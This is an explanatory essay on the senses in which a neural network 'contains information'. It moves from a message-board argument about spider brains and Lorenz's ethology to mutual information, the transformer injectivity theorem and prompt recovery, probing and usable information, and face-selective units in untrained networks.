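# What it means for a neural network to "contain information"

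## What do people mean when they say a network contains information?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by passing numbers through many simple connected units. Researchers and users often say that such a network "contains", "stores" or "encodes" information about grammar, a face or the text of a novel. They use these words to make at least three different claims, and one can be true of a network (or a brain) when the others are false.

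*Spider Brains and Knowledge*, an undated thread on the Straight Dope message board, mixes up the three uses. One participant had said that spiders know how to build webs, but soon conceded that "knowledge" was the wrong word and proposed "information" as a neutral term for whatever an animal has by instinct or learning. The argument for the new word was that genes make a spider build webs by directing the growth of its neurons and connections, and learning also leaves its results in neurons and connections. The argument continued that two small networks with identical connections are mathematically the same network, so if the structure is the same, the information is too, wherever it came from.

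One opponent compared the brain to a finished building, which is only a structure, whereas the architect's drawings are information because somebody can read and copy them. Another compared an animal and its genes to someone who owns an encyclopedia locked in a safe whose combination is lost, and who "has" the information but can do nothing with it. A third pointed out that a two-transistor circuit and a microprocessor running a short program can both make a light flash, but only the microprocessor will do some other job when its instructions change. This opponent was willing to speak of "knowledge" in the microprocessor but not in the circuit, which "simply can't help doing it."

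An opponent then asked what "contains information" meant. The first participant answered that mathematicians and computer scientists all think that neural networks store information, and later linked to some definitions. The opponent called it preposterous that a blank network, or one that had received only chaotic input, should contain any information. The opponent also complained that the first participant had shifted between three meanings of the phrase: having structures that DNA encodes, having structures associated with some process, and having knowledge of something.

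The thread is useful as an example of ordinary usage, not as expert testimony. The participants lost their tempers, and some of what they said about the science is wrong. People who largely accepted that genes build a spider's wiring, and that spiders aren't taught to make webs, still could not agree on whether a spider's brain contains information about webs.

### Three senses of the phrase

*Information by origin* is structure that some process put into the network, so saying that a network contains it is a claim about the network's history. A spider's web-building circuits contain information in this sense because natural selection shaped the genome that grows them.

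Biologists had a more careful version of the same argument decades ago. Konrad Lorenz, a founder of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), had described some behaviour as innate, and critics objected that all behaviour develops through interaction with the environment. Lorenz (1965) answered that two entirely independent mechanisms fit behaviour to the environment: the evolution of the species and adaptive change during the individual's life. On this revised view, the behaviour itself is no longer innate. Senchuk (1990) writes in *Behavior, Biology, and Information Theory* that Lorenz treated information about the environment as the innate component.

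The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) explains the idea with calluses. Those on a woman's palms hold information about where her skin gets rubbed, and the rubbing put it there. Ostriches are born with calluses that match the pressure points on their legs. Since rubbing cannot be the source of these, Lorenz placed the information in the genome, where selection had accumulated it. Daniel Lehrman, his best-known critic, objected to the accompanying picture of the genome as a blueprint. In a passage that Senchuk quotes, Lehrman pointed out that a blueprint has the same layout as the thing it depicts, but the arrangement of genes does not mirror the arrangement of the body. Lehrman's point seems right, and it limits the origin sense without refuting it, because a process can put structure into a brain even if nothing in the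 process resembles that structure.

A system has *information by association* when its internal states correlate with a stimulus or some property of the input. A nerve cell in a spider's leg that fires faster when a thread of the web vibrates carries information about the vibration, because an observer could predict the vibration from the firing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Information* (2007) calls this the uncontroversial but minimal notion, and its standard example is tree rings. People can use the rings to learn about past growing conditions, but the tree does not use them to control its growth or flowering.

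Information in this thin sense runs in both directions, so smoke carries information about fire and fire carries information about smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes that one variable cannot carry "false information" about another, since a poor correlation is just less information. But a sentence or a belief can be wrong about its subject, and philosophers call information with that kind of content *semantic*.

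*Information as knowledge* requires that a person, animal or network be able to use a fact to answer questions, act or make inferences. A participant in the spider thread used recipes as an example. A cook who knows a recipe can add to it, remove parts and arrive at a new dish, but nobody can do that with their own genes. People disagree about which of these abilities knowledge strictly requires, but ordinary speakers clearly expect some of them.

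One stickleback population illustrates all three senses. Browne's *Konrad Lorenz on Instinct and Phylogenetic Information* retells a report by the biologist Ernst Mayr about sticklebacks in a stream system on the Olympic Peninsula in Washington State. In most stickleback populations the courting male has a red belly, but in this one the males turned black about 8,000 years ago under pressure from local predators. When black females from this population could choose freely between a black male and a red-bellied one, they still chose the red male five times out of six.

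The female's preference contains information by origin, because it dates from a time when her ancestors' mates were red. Her response contains information by association, because it varies with the colour in front of her. Browne thinks she does not also know that red bellies mark good mates, and he calls the view that she does the "flamboyant" reading of Lorenz. His main reason is that animals acting on knowledge of a goal show persistence (they get back on course after a disturbance) and plasticity (they reach the goal by different routes from different starting points), while instinctive behaviour is typically rigid. A more modest position is that a representation *in* the fish guides her movements but is not information *for* the fish. Browne rejects this too for much of the instinctive behaviour of invertebrates and "lower" vertebrates, though he leaves the matter open for birds and mammals.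 He concludes that the fish carries physical traces of her ancestry, but that only the scientist who studies her has knowledge about it.

The argument from rigidity is good evidence against attributing goals to the fish. It is weaker evidence against the modest position, because a rigid mechanism could still use a stored representation. Browne's other argument, which separates the source of information from its content, is stronger against that position. A structure that came from an ancestral environment is not necessarily a statement about that environment.

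### The mitosis objection

The sharpest argument in the spider thread relies on the same gap. The opponent was arguing against the claim that structures DNA creates in the brain contain information. Among these structures are spindle fibres, which pull duplicated chromosomes apart during mitosis, the process by which a cell divides. (Mature neurons rarely divide, but other brain cells do, and so did the cells from which the neurons came.) Alexander the Great's brain had spindle fibres, so if the claim were true, his brain contained information about mitosis. But Alexander died more than two thousand years before anybody saw a chromosome, and he could neither understand nor exploit what his cells were doing. The opponent concluded that the claim was absurd.

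The defender replied that the example was badly chosen. Every cell in the body has the machinery of division, and there is no reason to think that particular neurons and connections encode it, whereas web-building presumably depends on particular ones. This distinction is fair, but as the opponent noticed, it changes the claim from "any structure that DNA creates" to "neural wiring that drives behaviour", and the difficulty remains. A tap below the kneecap makes the leg kick because of an inherited circuit through the spinal cord. That circuit is neural wiring that drives behaviour, yet a person can have a healthy knee jerk all their life without knowing the circuit exists.

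The objection shows that information by origin does not imply information as knowledge. Someone can inherit machinery for doing something, even neural machinery, without knowing about it. But the objection does not refute the origin claim itself, since Alexander's cells did contain structure that a long evolutionary process had put there. The conclusion looks absurd only to a reader who takes "his brain contained information on mitosis" to mean that Alexander knew about mitosis. The objection does not refute information by association either. The spindle takes different shapes at different stages of division, so a microscopist could tell the stage from the spindle even though Alexander knew nothing about it.

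The objection also leaves open whether a spider knows how to build a web. It shows that we can't tell from the structure alone, and that anyone who says the spider does know has to point to something more, such as what the spider can do with the structure besides build.

### Which process generated the structure?

A natural way to state the origin sense more precisely is that a network contains information when it has structure produced by a generating process. For artificial networks, this wording is ambiguous. The generating process may be whatever produced the *network*, such as a genome, a programmer or a training run, or whatever produced its training *data*, which statisticians call the data-generating process.

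Suppose an engineer trains a network to predict tomorrow's temperature from ten years of weather records. The claim that the network contains structure from a generating process could refer to the training algorithm, which produced the network's structure, or to the atmosphere and thermometers, which produced the records. This is trivially true of the algorithm, because every trained network has the structure that its training gave it. It is a substantial claim about the atmosphere, because the network might have learned something about how air masses move, or only that July is warmer than January, or a quirk of one faulty thermometer.

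Lorenz's theory gave "information" a similar double meaning. Browne explains that in Lorenz's account of learning, information is "environmental" both because it comes from the environment and because it is about the environment. Lorenz treated inherited information in the same way. The two meanings are easy to confuse in sticklebacks, because selection in an environment of red males produced a response to red. In artificial networks, one can easily occur without the other. An untrained network has a history, since a random number generator set its values, but it has no training data for its structure to reflect.

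### The parts of a network

The three senses apply to different parts of an artificial network. Its *weights* are the stored numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Its *activations* are the internal numbers it computes while processing a particular input. For example, a unit with weights 2 and −3 that receives the inputs 1 and 0.5 multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results: 2 × 1 − 3 × 0.5 = 0.5. If the second input rises to 1, the sum is −1, and many networks replace a negative sum with zero. In those networks, the activation falls from 0.5 to 0, while the weights stay the same. Large networks have billions of weights and pass activations through many layers of units.

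Before training, a program fills the weights with random numbers. These starting values are called the *initialization*, and a network that still has them is an *untrained network*. *Training* runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough repetitions the outputs improve, often even on examples that were not in the training data.

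A *language model* is a network that takes text, split into words and pieces of words called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Most current language models are *transformers*, which keep a separate list of activations for each token. At every layer, a step called attention updates each list using the lists of earlier tokens, so the activations at the word "it" can depend on a noun twenty words earlier.

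Origin claims are mostly about weights, since training produces the weights. Association claims are mostly about activations, since these change with the input. Knowledge claims involve both. A language model's ability to name the capital of France depends on its weights, but the ability shows only in what the model computes when asked.

Researchers often test for association with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a property of the input from another network's activations. For example, a researcher might feed a language model ten thousand sentences, record the activations for each, and label each sentence by whether its subject is singular or plural. The researcher then trains the probe on most of the sentences and tests it on the rest. If its accuracy is well above chance, the activations vary with grammatical number. This result doesn't show whether the language model uses that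 variation.

### Measuring information in bits

The association sense has a standard mathematics, which the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. It begins with *entropy*, the average uncertainty of a random variable. If a variable X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and the unit is the bit. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* builds up to this formula with coins and with the raven from Edgar Allan Poe's poem. The raven answers every question with "nevermore", so its answers have an entropy of 0 bits: there was never any doubt about what it would say. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Two fair coins have four equally likely outcomes and an entropy of 2 bits, and a fair die has about 2.58. Bias lowers the figure, because a biased coin is easier to predict. One that lands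 heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits.

*Mutual information* is the number of bits of uncertainty about one variable that are removed by learning another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains after learning Y. Let X be the result of tossing two fair coins, so H(X) = 2 bits. If Y is the result of the first coin, 1 bit of uncertainty remains about the second, and I(X;Y) = 2 − 1 = 1 bit. If Y is the number of heads, a count of zero or two determines both results, while a count of one, which happens half the time, leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which coin came up heads. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore half a bit, and I(X;Y) = 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 bits. If Y is the result of a third, unrelated coin, I(X;Y) = 0.

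The amount of information Y gives about X depends as much on the choice of X as on the choice of Y. Suppose somebody reveals only whether the two coins match. That gives 1 bit about the pair, since it cuts four possibilities to two, but 0 bits about the first coin alone, which is still as likely to be heads as tails. So a claim that some activations contain a certain number of bits is incomplete unless it includes what the bits are about.

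For a network, X can be a property of the input and Y the activations. The measure applies to both trained and untrained networks. If every weight is zero, the activations are the same for every input and the mutual information is zero, so the "blank network" of the spider thread does exist. Random weights, however, generally produce different activations for different inputs. Part of the confusion comes from everyday speech, in which information is the opposite of noise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005) opens with this contrast between information and randomness. Entropy doesn't follow this contrast, since among sources with a given set of symbols, the one that produces them all with equal probability has the highest entropy.

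Mutual information does not measure knowledge. A participant in the spider thread was mistaken in saying that information theory's standard definition of information is knowledge communicated about some fact. In his introduction to Shannon's theory, excerpted in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver's Introduction*, Weaver warned that information in the theory "must not be confused with meaning", and that a message full of meaning and a message of pure nonsense can contain exactly the same amount of information. The opposing participant, who appealed to mathematicians and computer scientists, had a stronger case in saying that networks can carry information in their sense, but carrying information in that sense does not give the spider any more knowledge. Shannon himself doubted that a single concept of information would serve every application of the field.

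Entropy and mutual information are calculated from probabilities, so they describe what a source tends to produce and do not directly apply to a single object, such as a particular file of weights. The usual measure for a single object is its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a low Kolmogorov complexity because a one-line program can print it, while a record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record.

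## How much of its input does a network's internal state keep?

The mutual information I(X;Z) between a network's input X and the activations Z at one of its layers should be the number of bits about the input that the layer keeps. For most artificial networks, the formula gives a correct but nearly useless answer.

### Why the measure degenerates

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(X;Z) also equals H(Z) − H(Z|X), where H(Z|X) is the uncertainty about the activations that remains for somebody who knows the input. An ordinary network with fixed weights is deterministic, meaning that the same input always produces the same activations. H(Z|X) is therefore zero, and I(X;Z) = H(Z).

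Suppose a network receives one of eight equally likely inputs, which amounts to 3 bits of uncertainty. If it produces a different state for each input, H(Z) is also 3 bits, the full entropy of the input. If it merges the inputs into four pairs, H(Z) falls to 2 bits. The mutual information depends only on which inputs share a state. It stays the same whether the states are far apart or differ only in the ninth decimal place, and whether the layer sorts the inputs by meaning or scrambles them.

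With continuous inputs, the mutual information can even be infinite. A brightness value chosen at random between 0 and 1 has infinitely many binary digits, each as unpredictable as a coin toss. If a unit divides the value by a million, an exact reading of the result is still enough to recover every digit. *Entropy and mutual information in models of deep neural networks* (Gabrié, Manoel and colleagues, 2018) points out that mutual information between continuous variables stays finite only when there is some noise.

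Researchers who wanted a finite measure of this information had to limit the precision of the activations, and a dispute about how networks learn came to depend on how they did it. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby proposed in 2017 that training has two phases, in which the network first fits its training data and then "compresses", discarding information about the input that the task does not require. The idea comes from information-bottleneck theory, which holds that a good internal state keeps as much information as possible about the right answer and as little as possible about everything else. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby measured compression by dividing the range of each activation into bins and treating all values in a bin as equal.

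The measured information depends on both the bin width and the scale of the activations. Suppose four equally likely inputs produce the activations 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. Bins of width 0.5 group the first two values together and the last two together, so the measured information is 1 bit. Bins of width 0.25 separate all four values, so it is 2 bits. If the network multiplies the activations by ten, the wider bins also separate them and give 2 bits, although the network has learned nothing new about its input.

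Saxe and colleagues repeated the experiments in 2018 with a different estimator. According to Gabrié and colleagues, Saxe's group found that the measured information behaved very differently during training when they changed the non-linearity, the function that each unit applies to its sum. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (Kleinman, Achille and colleagues, 2020) cites both Saxe's group and Goldfeld and colleagues (2018) for the finding that bin size affects the estimate. Gabrié's group trained networks without noise and added a little only in the calculation, a choice they call "somewhat arbitrary". In their experiments, the relation between compression and good performance on new data "remains elusive".

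Networks may still discard irrelevant detail, but a curve of falling mutual information may show activations clustering in the same bins. A reader can't interpret the curve without knowing which bins or noise the measurement used.

### Why a transformer gives every prompt its own state

The infinities don't arise with text, because a model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length accepts only finitely many prompts. It was unclear whether different prompts ever end in the same state. There was reason to expect that they did, because some parts of a transformer produce the same output from different lists of numbers. Normalization, for instance, subtracts the average of a list from each entry, so (1, 2, 3) and (11, 12, 13) come out identical.

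Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the map from prompts to a decoder-only transformer's activations at the last token is *injective* with probability 1 over the random initialization, meaning that no two prompts produce the same activations there. In a decoder-only transformer, the activations at each token depend only on that token and earlier ones, and the model uses those at the last token to predict what comes next.

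The proof takes two different prompts, s and s′, and treats the squared distance between their last-token states as a function of the weights θ:

h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. Every component of the model is *real-analytic*, meaning that a convergent power series describes it exactly near any point, so h is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which has no volume, as a curve on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing one choice of weights that separates the two prompts. If the prompts differ in their last token, the researchers set the weights so that the final state is that token's starting list of numbers plus a marker of its position. If the last tokens match, they make the last position attend almost entirely to the first place where the prompts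 differ.

The simplest analogy is a network that multiplies its input by a single weight w. The inputs 1 and 2 produce the outputs w and 2w. The squared distance between them is w², so they collide, meaning they are equal, only if w is exactly zero. At that weight the network outputs zero for every input, but a random draw from a continuous range has probability zero of producing it. In a real model, the weights that make a given pair of prompts collide form a more complicated set, but it still has zero volume. Because there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights at which at least one pair collides also has zero volume.

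After any finite number of training steps, there is still zero probability that the weights fall in that set and produce a collision. Each step of gradient descent is a real-analytic map from old weights to new ones. It can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but, apart from exceptions of measure zero, it can't flatten a region with volume into one with zero volume.

The theorem requires real-analytic non-linearities, an initialization drawn from a continuous distribution, and training steps of moderate size. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known language models and found that all of them use such non-linearities. The older rule that replaces negative sums with zero is not real-analytic. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, adds that the argument does not cover training that clips weights or gradients or updates weights at low precision,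 all of which are common. An engineer can also force a collision by giving two tokens identical starting numbers.

The theorem also assumes real numbers with unlimited precision, which no computer has. The last-token state of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B is a list of 4,096 numbers, and at 16 bits per number it can take at most 2^65,536 values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or roughly 17 bits per token, so there are more than 2^67,000 possible prompts of 4,000 tokens, and some of them must share a state. Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish, so the prompts that people write could still all have different states.

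### Collision tests and prompt recovery

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web text and computer code, compared about 5 billion pairs in each of several trained models, and found no collisions. A pair counted as a collision only if its states were within 0.000001 of each other, and the closest last-token states in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B were 0.62 apart. They then took the ten prompts with the most similar states, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model. The closest pairs they inspected were snippets of code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

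One test checked whether a model's internal state keeps irrelevant detail. It used 10,000 random 50-token passages from Wikipedia, each followed by the same unfinished sentence, "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever came before. Even so, the last-token states remained distinct in all three models tested, so each state depended on the preceding passage even though that passage didn't affect the next word.

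No finite search can establish injectivity, as *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?* (2026) notes about a similar check on models of genetic sequences. The tests suggest that collisions between ordinary prompts are very unlikely, but the general claim depends on the proof.

Nikolaou's group wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the activations at every token position in one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so the algorithm tries tokens until one reproduces that state. It then keeps that token and does the same for the second position, and so on. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, a tenth of them random strings, it recovered every token from GPT-2 Small (an early OpenAI language model) in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took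 over an hour per prompt. The theorem implies that the last state alone determines the whole prompt, but the group left an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state alone to future work.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. Their method adjusts an imaginary token, whose starting numbers can take any values, until the model's state matches the target. It then looks for a real token with similar starting numbers. On ten-token prompts from web text, it recovered 66.9% exactly, and 97.5% after they doubled the number of search steps and widened the list of candidates from 2,000 to 10,000. The errors were mostly common function words, whose starting numbers are close to those of many other tokens. SIPIT recovered all of the 100 prompts on which they compared the methods, and was at least 27 times faster.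 The activations therefore contained the words that the newer method's search failed to find.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) gives a short argument that extends the theorem to a model's output, meaning the full list of next-token probabilities, with the same caveat about finite precision. However, the theorem does not work in the other direction, because most possible states belong to no prompt. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), "steering" a model by adding a vector to its activations almost surely produces a state that no text could have produced.

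The theorem applies at initialization as well as after training, so a transformer with random weights also keeps the whole prompt in its last-token state. The collision and recovery tests described above used trained models, so for untrained ones this conclusion depends on the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a probe's failure is not due to missing information. By the same reasoning, the presence of information that a probe detects is no evidence that training put it there.

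### Do random networks discard almost everything?

The "scarce channels" view, an informal hypothesis about neural networks and brains, holds that a randomly initialized network throws out nearly all information about its input by default and passes little of it around to its many parts.

This claim is false for transformers, and for much simpler networks too, if it is about exact mutual information. If every layer is as wide as the input and the non-linearity is reversible, each layer multiplies its input by a random square matrix and then applies a reversible function. A random square matrix has an inverse with probability 1, so the entire network is reversible. A layer narrower than its input can lose information, but then the narrowness contributes to the loss at least as much as the randomness does.

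The hypothesis makes more sense if recovery has to tolerate some noise. If a signal has a standard deviation of about 1, the added noise has one of about 0.1, and both follow a bell curve, the mutual information between the signal and its noisy version is ½ log₂(1 + 1²/0.1²), or about 3.3 bits. If a network shrinks the signal a hundredfold before the noise is added, the mutual information drops to about 0.007 bits, even though shrinking is reversible and loses no information on its own. A random network that squeezed its states together this way would keep almost no information about its input in practice, although without noise the input could be recovered exactly.

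Whether real networks do this is an empirical matter, and the evidence mostly suggests that transformers don't. Von Strauss measured how far apart the hardest-to-separate prompts lie, using models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen families. He found no collisions at full precision or after rounding the activations to 8 bits, and a modest number after rounding them to 4 bits. The states of the hardest pairs also moved closer together, relative to how many tokens the prompts differed in, as prompts got longer. So there is a level of noise at which information starts to disappear. (Nikolaou's group found no collisions with 4-bit *weights*, which is a milder test, because it changes the network without rounding the states that come out of it.)

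Von Strauss also trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and repeated the measurements during training. After he corrected for the overall size of the activations, the separation between states stayed within a narrow range and did not drift. If random initialization had crowded the states together, training should have moved them apart. The test covers only one small model, and distances between nearest neighbours do not show how well any particular fact about the prompt survives noise. Still, it is the most direct test available, and it gives little support to the noise-tolerant version of the hypothesis.

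An older result on images also poses a problem for it. In 2016, He, Wang and Hopcroft compared a trained convolutional network (a type that scans an image with many small filters) with one of the same design but random weights, in *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced at some layer, then started from an image of noise and adjusted its pixels until its activations matched the recorded ones. The reconstructions from random weights were closer to the original than those from trained weights, and they converged faster. Doubling the number of steps did not improve the trained network's reconstructions.

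The main random network was not wholly random, because the researchers drew several sets of weights for each layer and kept the set that best reconstructed a picture of a monkey. But a network with purely random weights also beat the trained one in a comparison on one photograph. The experiment shows that someone can recover a recognizable photograph from a network that has learned nothing. It does not prove that the trained network holds fewer bits, because it measures how well a particular search succeeds, and that search may be easier in a random network.

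Another defence of the hypothesis works only if the observer does not know the weights. Let an input x be +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let a unit multiply it by a weight w that is also +1 or −1 at random. Somebody who knows w can work out x from the product and gains 1 bit, but somebody who doesn't gains nothing, because the product is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever x was. An outsider can therefore learn very little about the input from the activations of a random network. But SIPIT uses the weights, and a researcher can work out what a fixed network's states stand for by training a probe on labelled examples.

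The scarce-channels idea seems partly right, in that a random network does not pass information along in a form that is easy to use. Mutual information does not measure how easy information is to use.

### Nothing more than the sentence

Researchers who probe language models met the same difficulty before anyone proved the injectivity theorem. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) treated a probe as a way to estimate the mutual information between a word's activations and a linguistic property, such as the word's part of speech, and showed that even a perfect estimate would reveal nothing about the network.

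Their argument uses the *data-processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory. If R is any variable and f any function, then for every property T

I(T; f(R)) ≤ I(T; R)

Processing data can lose information about a property such as grammar but can never add any, because anyone who has the data can do the same processing. BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, computes its activations from the input sentence, so they can't hold more information about the sentence's grammar than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, some function turns the activations back into the sentence. The sentence then can't hold more than the activations either, so the two amounts are equal.

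Pimentel and colleagues assumed that each sentence produces unique activations, and defended this only briefly by arguing that sentences are countable and points in a continuous space are not. A theorem by Nikolaou and colleagues now supports the assumption for decoder-only models. These do not include BERT, whose activations at each word also depend on later words. Wherever the assumption holds, the activations contain as much information about syntax as the sentence does, and that amount is a property of the language.

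Their experiments compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers regardless of its sentence, in eleven languages. By the data-processing inequality, BERT's activations must hold at least as much information about part of speech as fastText's list, because the word itself can be worked out from them. Yet when they trained powerful probes to predict part of speech, the probes did better with BERT in only five languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and only 0.23 with fastText. With limited training data, the probes failed to extract all the information in BERT's activations.

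Pimentel and colleagues suggested that future work should define "ease of extraction" more rigorously, which they did not attempt themselves.

### Usable information

One definition starts by fixing who does the extracting. Choose a limited class V of decoders, such as all logistic probes or all networks of a certain size. Each decoder q takes the activations z and assigns a probability q(y|z) to every possible value of the property Y. The *usable information* is the uncertainty about Y that the best decoder in the class removes:

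I_V(Z → Y) = H(Y) − min over q in V of the average of −log₂ q(y|z)

The average on the right is the *cross-entropy*, a penalty in bits that is small when the decoder gives the true value a high probability. Kleinman and colleagues estimate it by training a small neural network as the decoder and measuring its cross-entropy on examples it was not trained on. Xu and colleagues set out the general theory in 2020 under the name V-information. Usable information never exceeds mutual information, because a decoder's cross-entropy is the true remaining uncertainty plus an extra penalty for errors in its probabilities. If V contains every possible decoder, the extra penalty disappears and the two quantities are equal.

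The smallest example where they differ uses two fair coin tosses, a and b, each 0 or 1. The network's two activations are a and c = a XOR b, which is 1 when the tosses differ and 0 when they match.

| a | b | c = a XOR b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Anyone who has both activations can recover b, because b is 1 exactly when a and c differ. Together, the activations therefore hold the full 1 bit of information about b. Either activation alone holds none, because b is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever its value.

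Now suppose the decoder is a logistic probe, the most common kind. It computes a score w₀ + w₁a + w₂c and converts it into a probability that b is 1, with a score of zero meaning one half. The activations (a, c) are (0, 1) or (1, 0) when b is 1, and (0, 0) or (1, 1) when b is 0. In each case the two possible scores add up to 2w₀ + w₁ + w₂, so the probe's average score is the same whether b is 1 or 0, whatever its weights. Because a confident mistake raises the logarithmic loss more than an equally confident correct answer lowers it, the probe does best with all its weights set to zero, which gives a probability of one half every time. Its loss is then 1 bit per example, and the usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

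(A straight-line rule can still classify three of the four cases correctly. But a logistic probe that adopts such a rule pays so much for the fourth case that its cross-entropy is above 1 bit. "The probe extracts nothing" is a statement about bits, and accuracy can look different.)

Another layer can add a unit d that computes a + c − 1 and replaces a negative result with zero, so d is 1 only when a and c are both 1. Then b = a + c − 2d in all four cases, and a logistic probe on a, c and d can predict b with confidence arbitrarily close to 100%. The new unit raises the usable information about b from 0 bits to 1, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

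This does not contradict the data-processing inequality, which assumes observers who can compute anything. The extra layer doesn't help them because they could do its computation themselves. A logistic probe can't compute d, but if the network computes it first, the layer and probe together form a decoder outside the original class. Most of what a trained network does for its later layers is to make information easier to decode in this way. For example, a photograph's pixels already determine whether it shows a cat, and the network only converts that information into a form that a simple final step can read.

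Kleinman and colleagues found that usable information can also fall. In one of their tasks, a network receives the mix of red and green squares on a checkerboard and the colours of two targets, one on the left and one on the right, and must pick the side whose target matches the dominant colour. The correct side is the XOR of the dominant colour and the arrangement of the targets, so neither helps to predict it alone. After training, the last layer of a small network had 1 bit of usable information about the side and approximately none about the dominant colour, although the network needs that colour to find the side. Usable information about the side was also high in the earlier layers. The decoder was a neural network that could compute the XOR itself, so a logistic probe might well have given different results.

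They found a similar pattern in a larger network that sorted photographs of ten kinds of object into two arbitrary groups of five. Early in training, its last layer gained usable information about which of the ten kinds a photograph showed. Around the hundredth pass through the data, it lost this information and kept only the single bit the task required. This resembles the compression phase that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported, but measuring it did not involve grouping activation values into bins. A fall in usable information does not show that the layer has discarded the object's kind, because a stronger decoder might still recover it.

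The figure therefore depends on the choice of decoders, and no choice is obviously correct. As Pimentel and colleagues point out, a probe with a single hidden layer can represent any reasonable function if the layer is wide enough, so the number of layers does not determine how powerful a probe is. Researchers have designed control experiments for this problem. Kleinman's group chose a small neural network because later layers perform the same sort of operations, which makes it a plausible, though inexact, stand-in for the rest of the model. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls a language model's activations a "functionally lossless copy" of the user's text, and lists as an open question how the part that an outsider can recover relates to the directions that the model uses for prediction.

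## What does it show when a unit, a probe or a feature tracks a property of the input?

A transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps its whole prompt in its activations, so a strong enough decoder could find any property of the prompt there. Researchers usually report something more specific, such as a unit that responds to faces, a simple probe that predicts parts of speech, or a sparse-autoencoder feature that is active on one kind of text. Repeating the measurement on an untrained network tests whether the network learned these things, and untrained networks have done surprisingly well on all three.

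### Face units without training

Neuroscientists call a neuron face-selective if it fires more for faces than for other pictures. Monkeys have such neurons, and researchers disagree about whether an animal has to see faces to develop them. Monkeys that grow up without seeing faces lack normal face areas, but people blind from birth have them. An artificial network allows a cleaner test, because a researcher can examine it before it has received any pictures.

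In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, random weights and removed its final classification layers. They showed it greyscale pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs, matched for brightness, contrast, size and position. A unit counted as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures (P < 0.001). Across 100 random networks, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer were face-selective.

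With so many units, about 43 would pass this threshold by luck even if none responded differently to faces, and only half of those would favour faces. The group also tested the selected units on faces that were not used to select them, including 50 computer-generated ones. The units again responded more to faces than to other pictures, which units that had passed by luck would not do.

The units responded no more strongly to scrambled faces, or to images that keep a face's texture but lose its layout, than to other objects, so they were not simply responding to eyes or skin texture. They also responded less to upside-down faces than to upright ones. Varying the spread of the random weights from 5% to 200% of the standard value made little difference. In an earlier conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues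 had reported finding such units after randomly permuting AlexNet's weights.

The first two layers had almost no face-selective units, while about 0.5% of units in each of the next three layers were face-selective. Baek's group proposes that a unit in a deeper layer responds to a random combination of simpler random patterns, and that it will respond to most faces if that combination happens to match the rough layout most front-facing faces share. Little in this explanation is specific to faces. The group tested it with 1,000 kinds of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found selective units for 39 of them, including the gazania, a flower with a simple radial shape. Kinds of object whose pictures produced similar responses in the network tended to have more selective units (a correlation of 0.59).

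Calling a unit a "face unit" means only that, among the test pictures, it responds most strongly to faces, not that the network has a category of faces. Baek's group says these units let the network detect faces, but detection depended on a separate classifier, which the researchers trained on labelled pictures. Using the responses of just the 465 face-selective units, the classifier did about as well as it did using all 43,264 units. It also succeeded using units selective for the other objects, which makes sense because there were only five kinds of object, and a unit that responds to flowers helps to rule out a face.

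Other distinctions among faces are harder for an untrained network. *Challenging the Classical View* describes a test on a different image network with random weights. A new output layer learned to label faces from two camera angles and was then tested on a third. It labelled about 16% of facial expressions correctly, close to chance, and between 6% and 14% of identities, depending on the network layer used.

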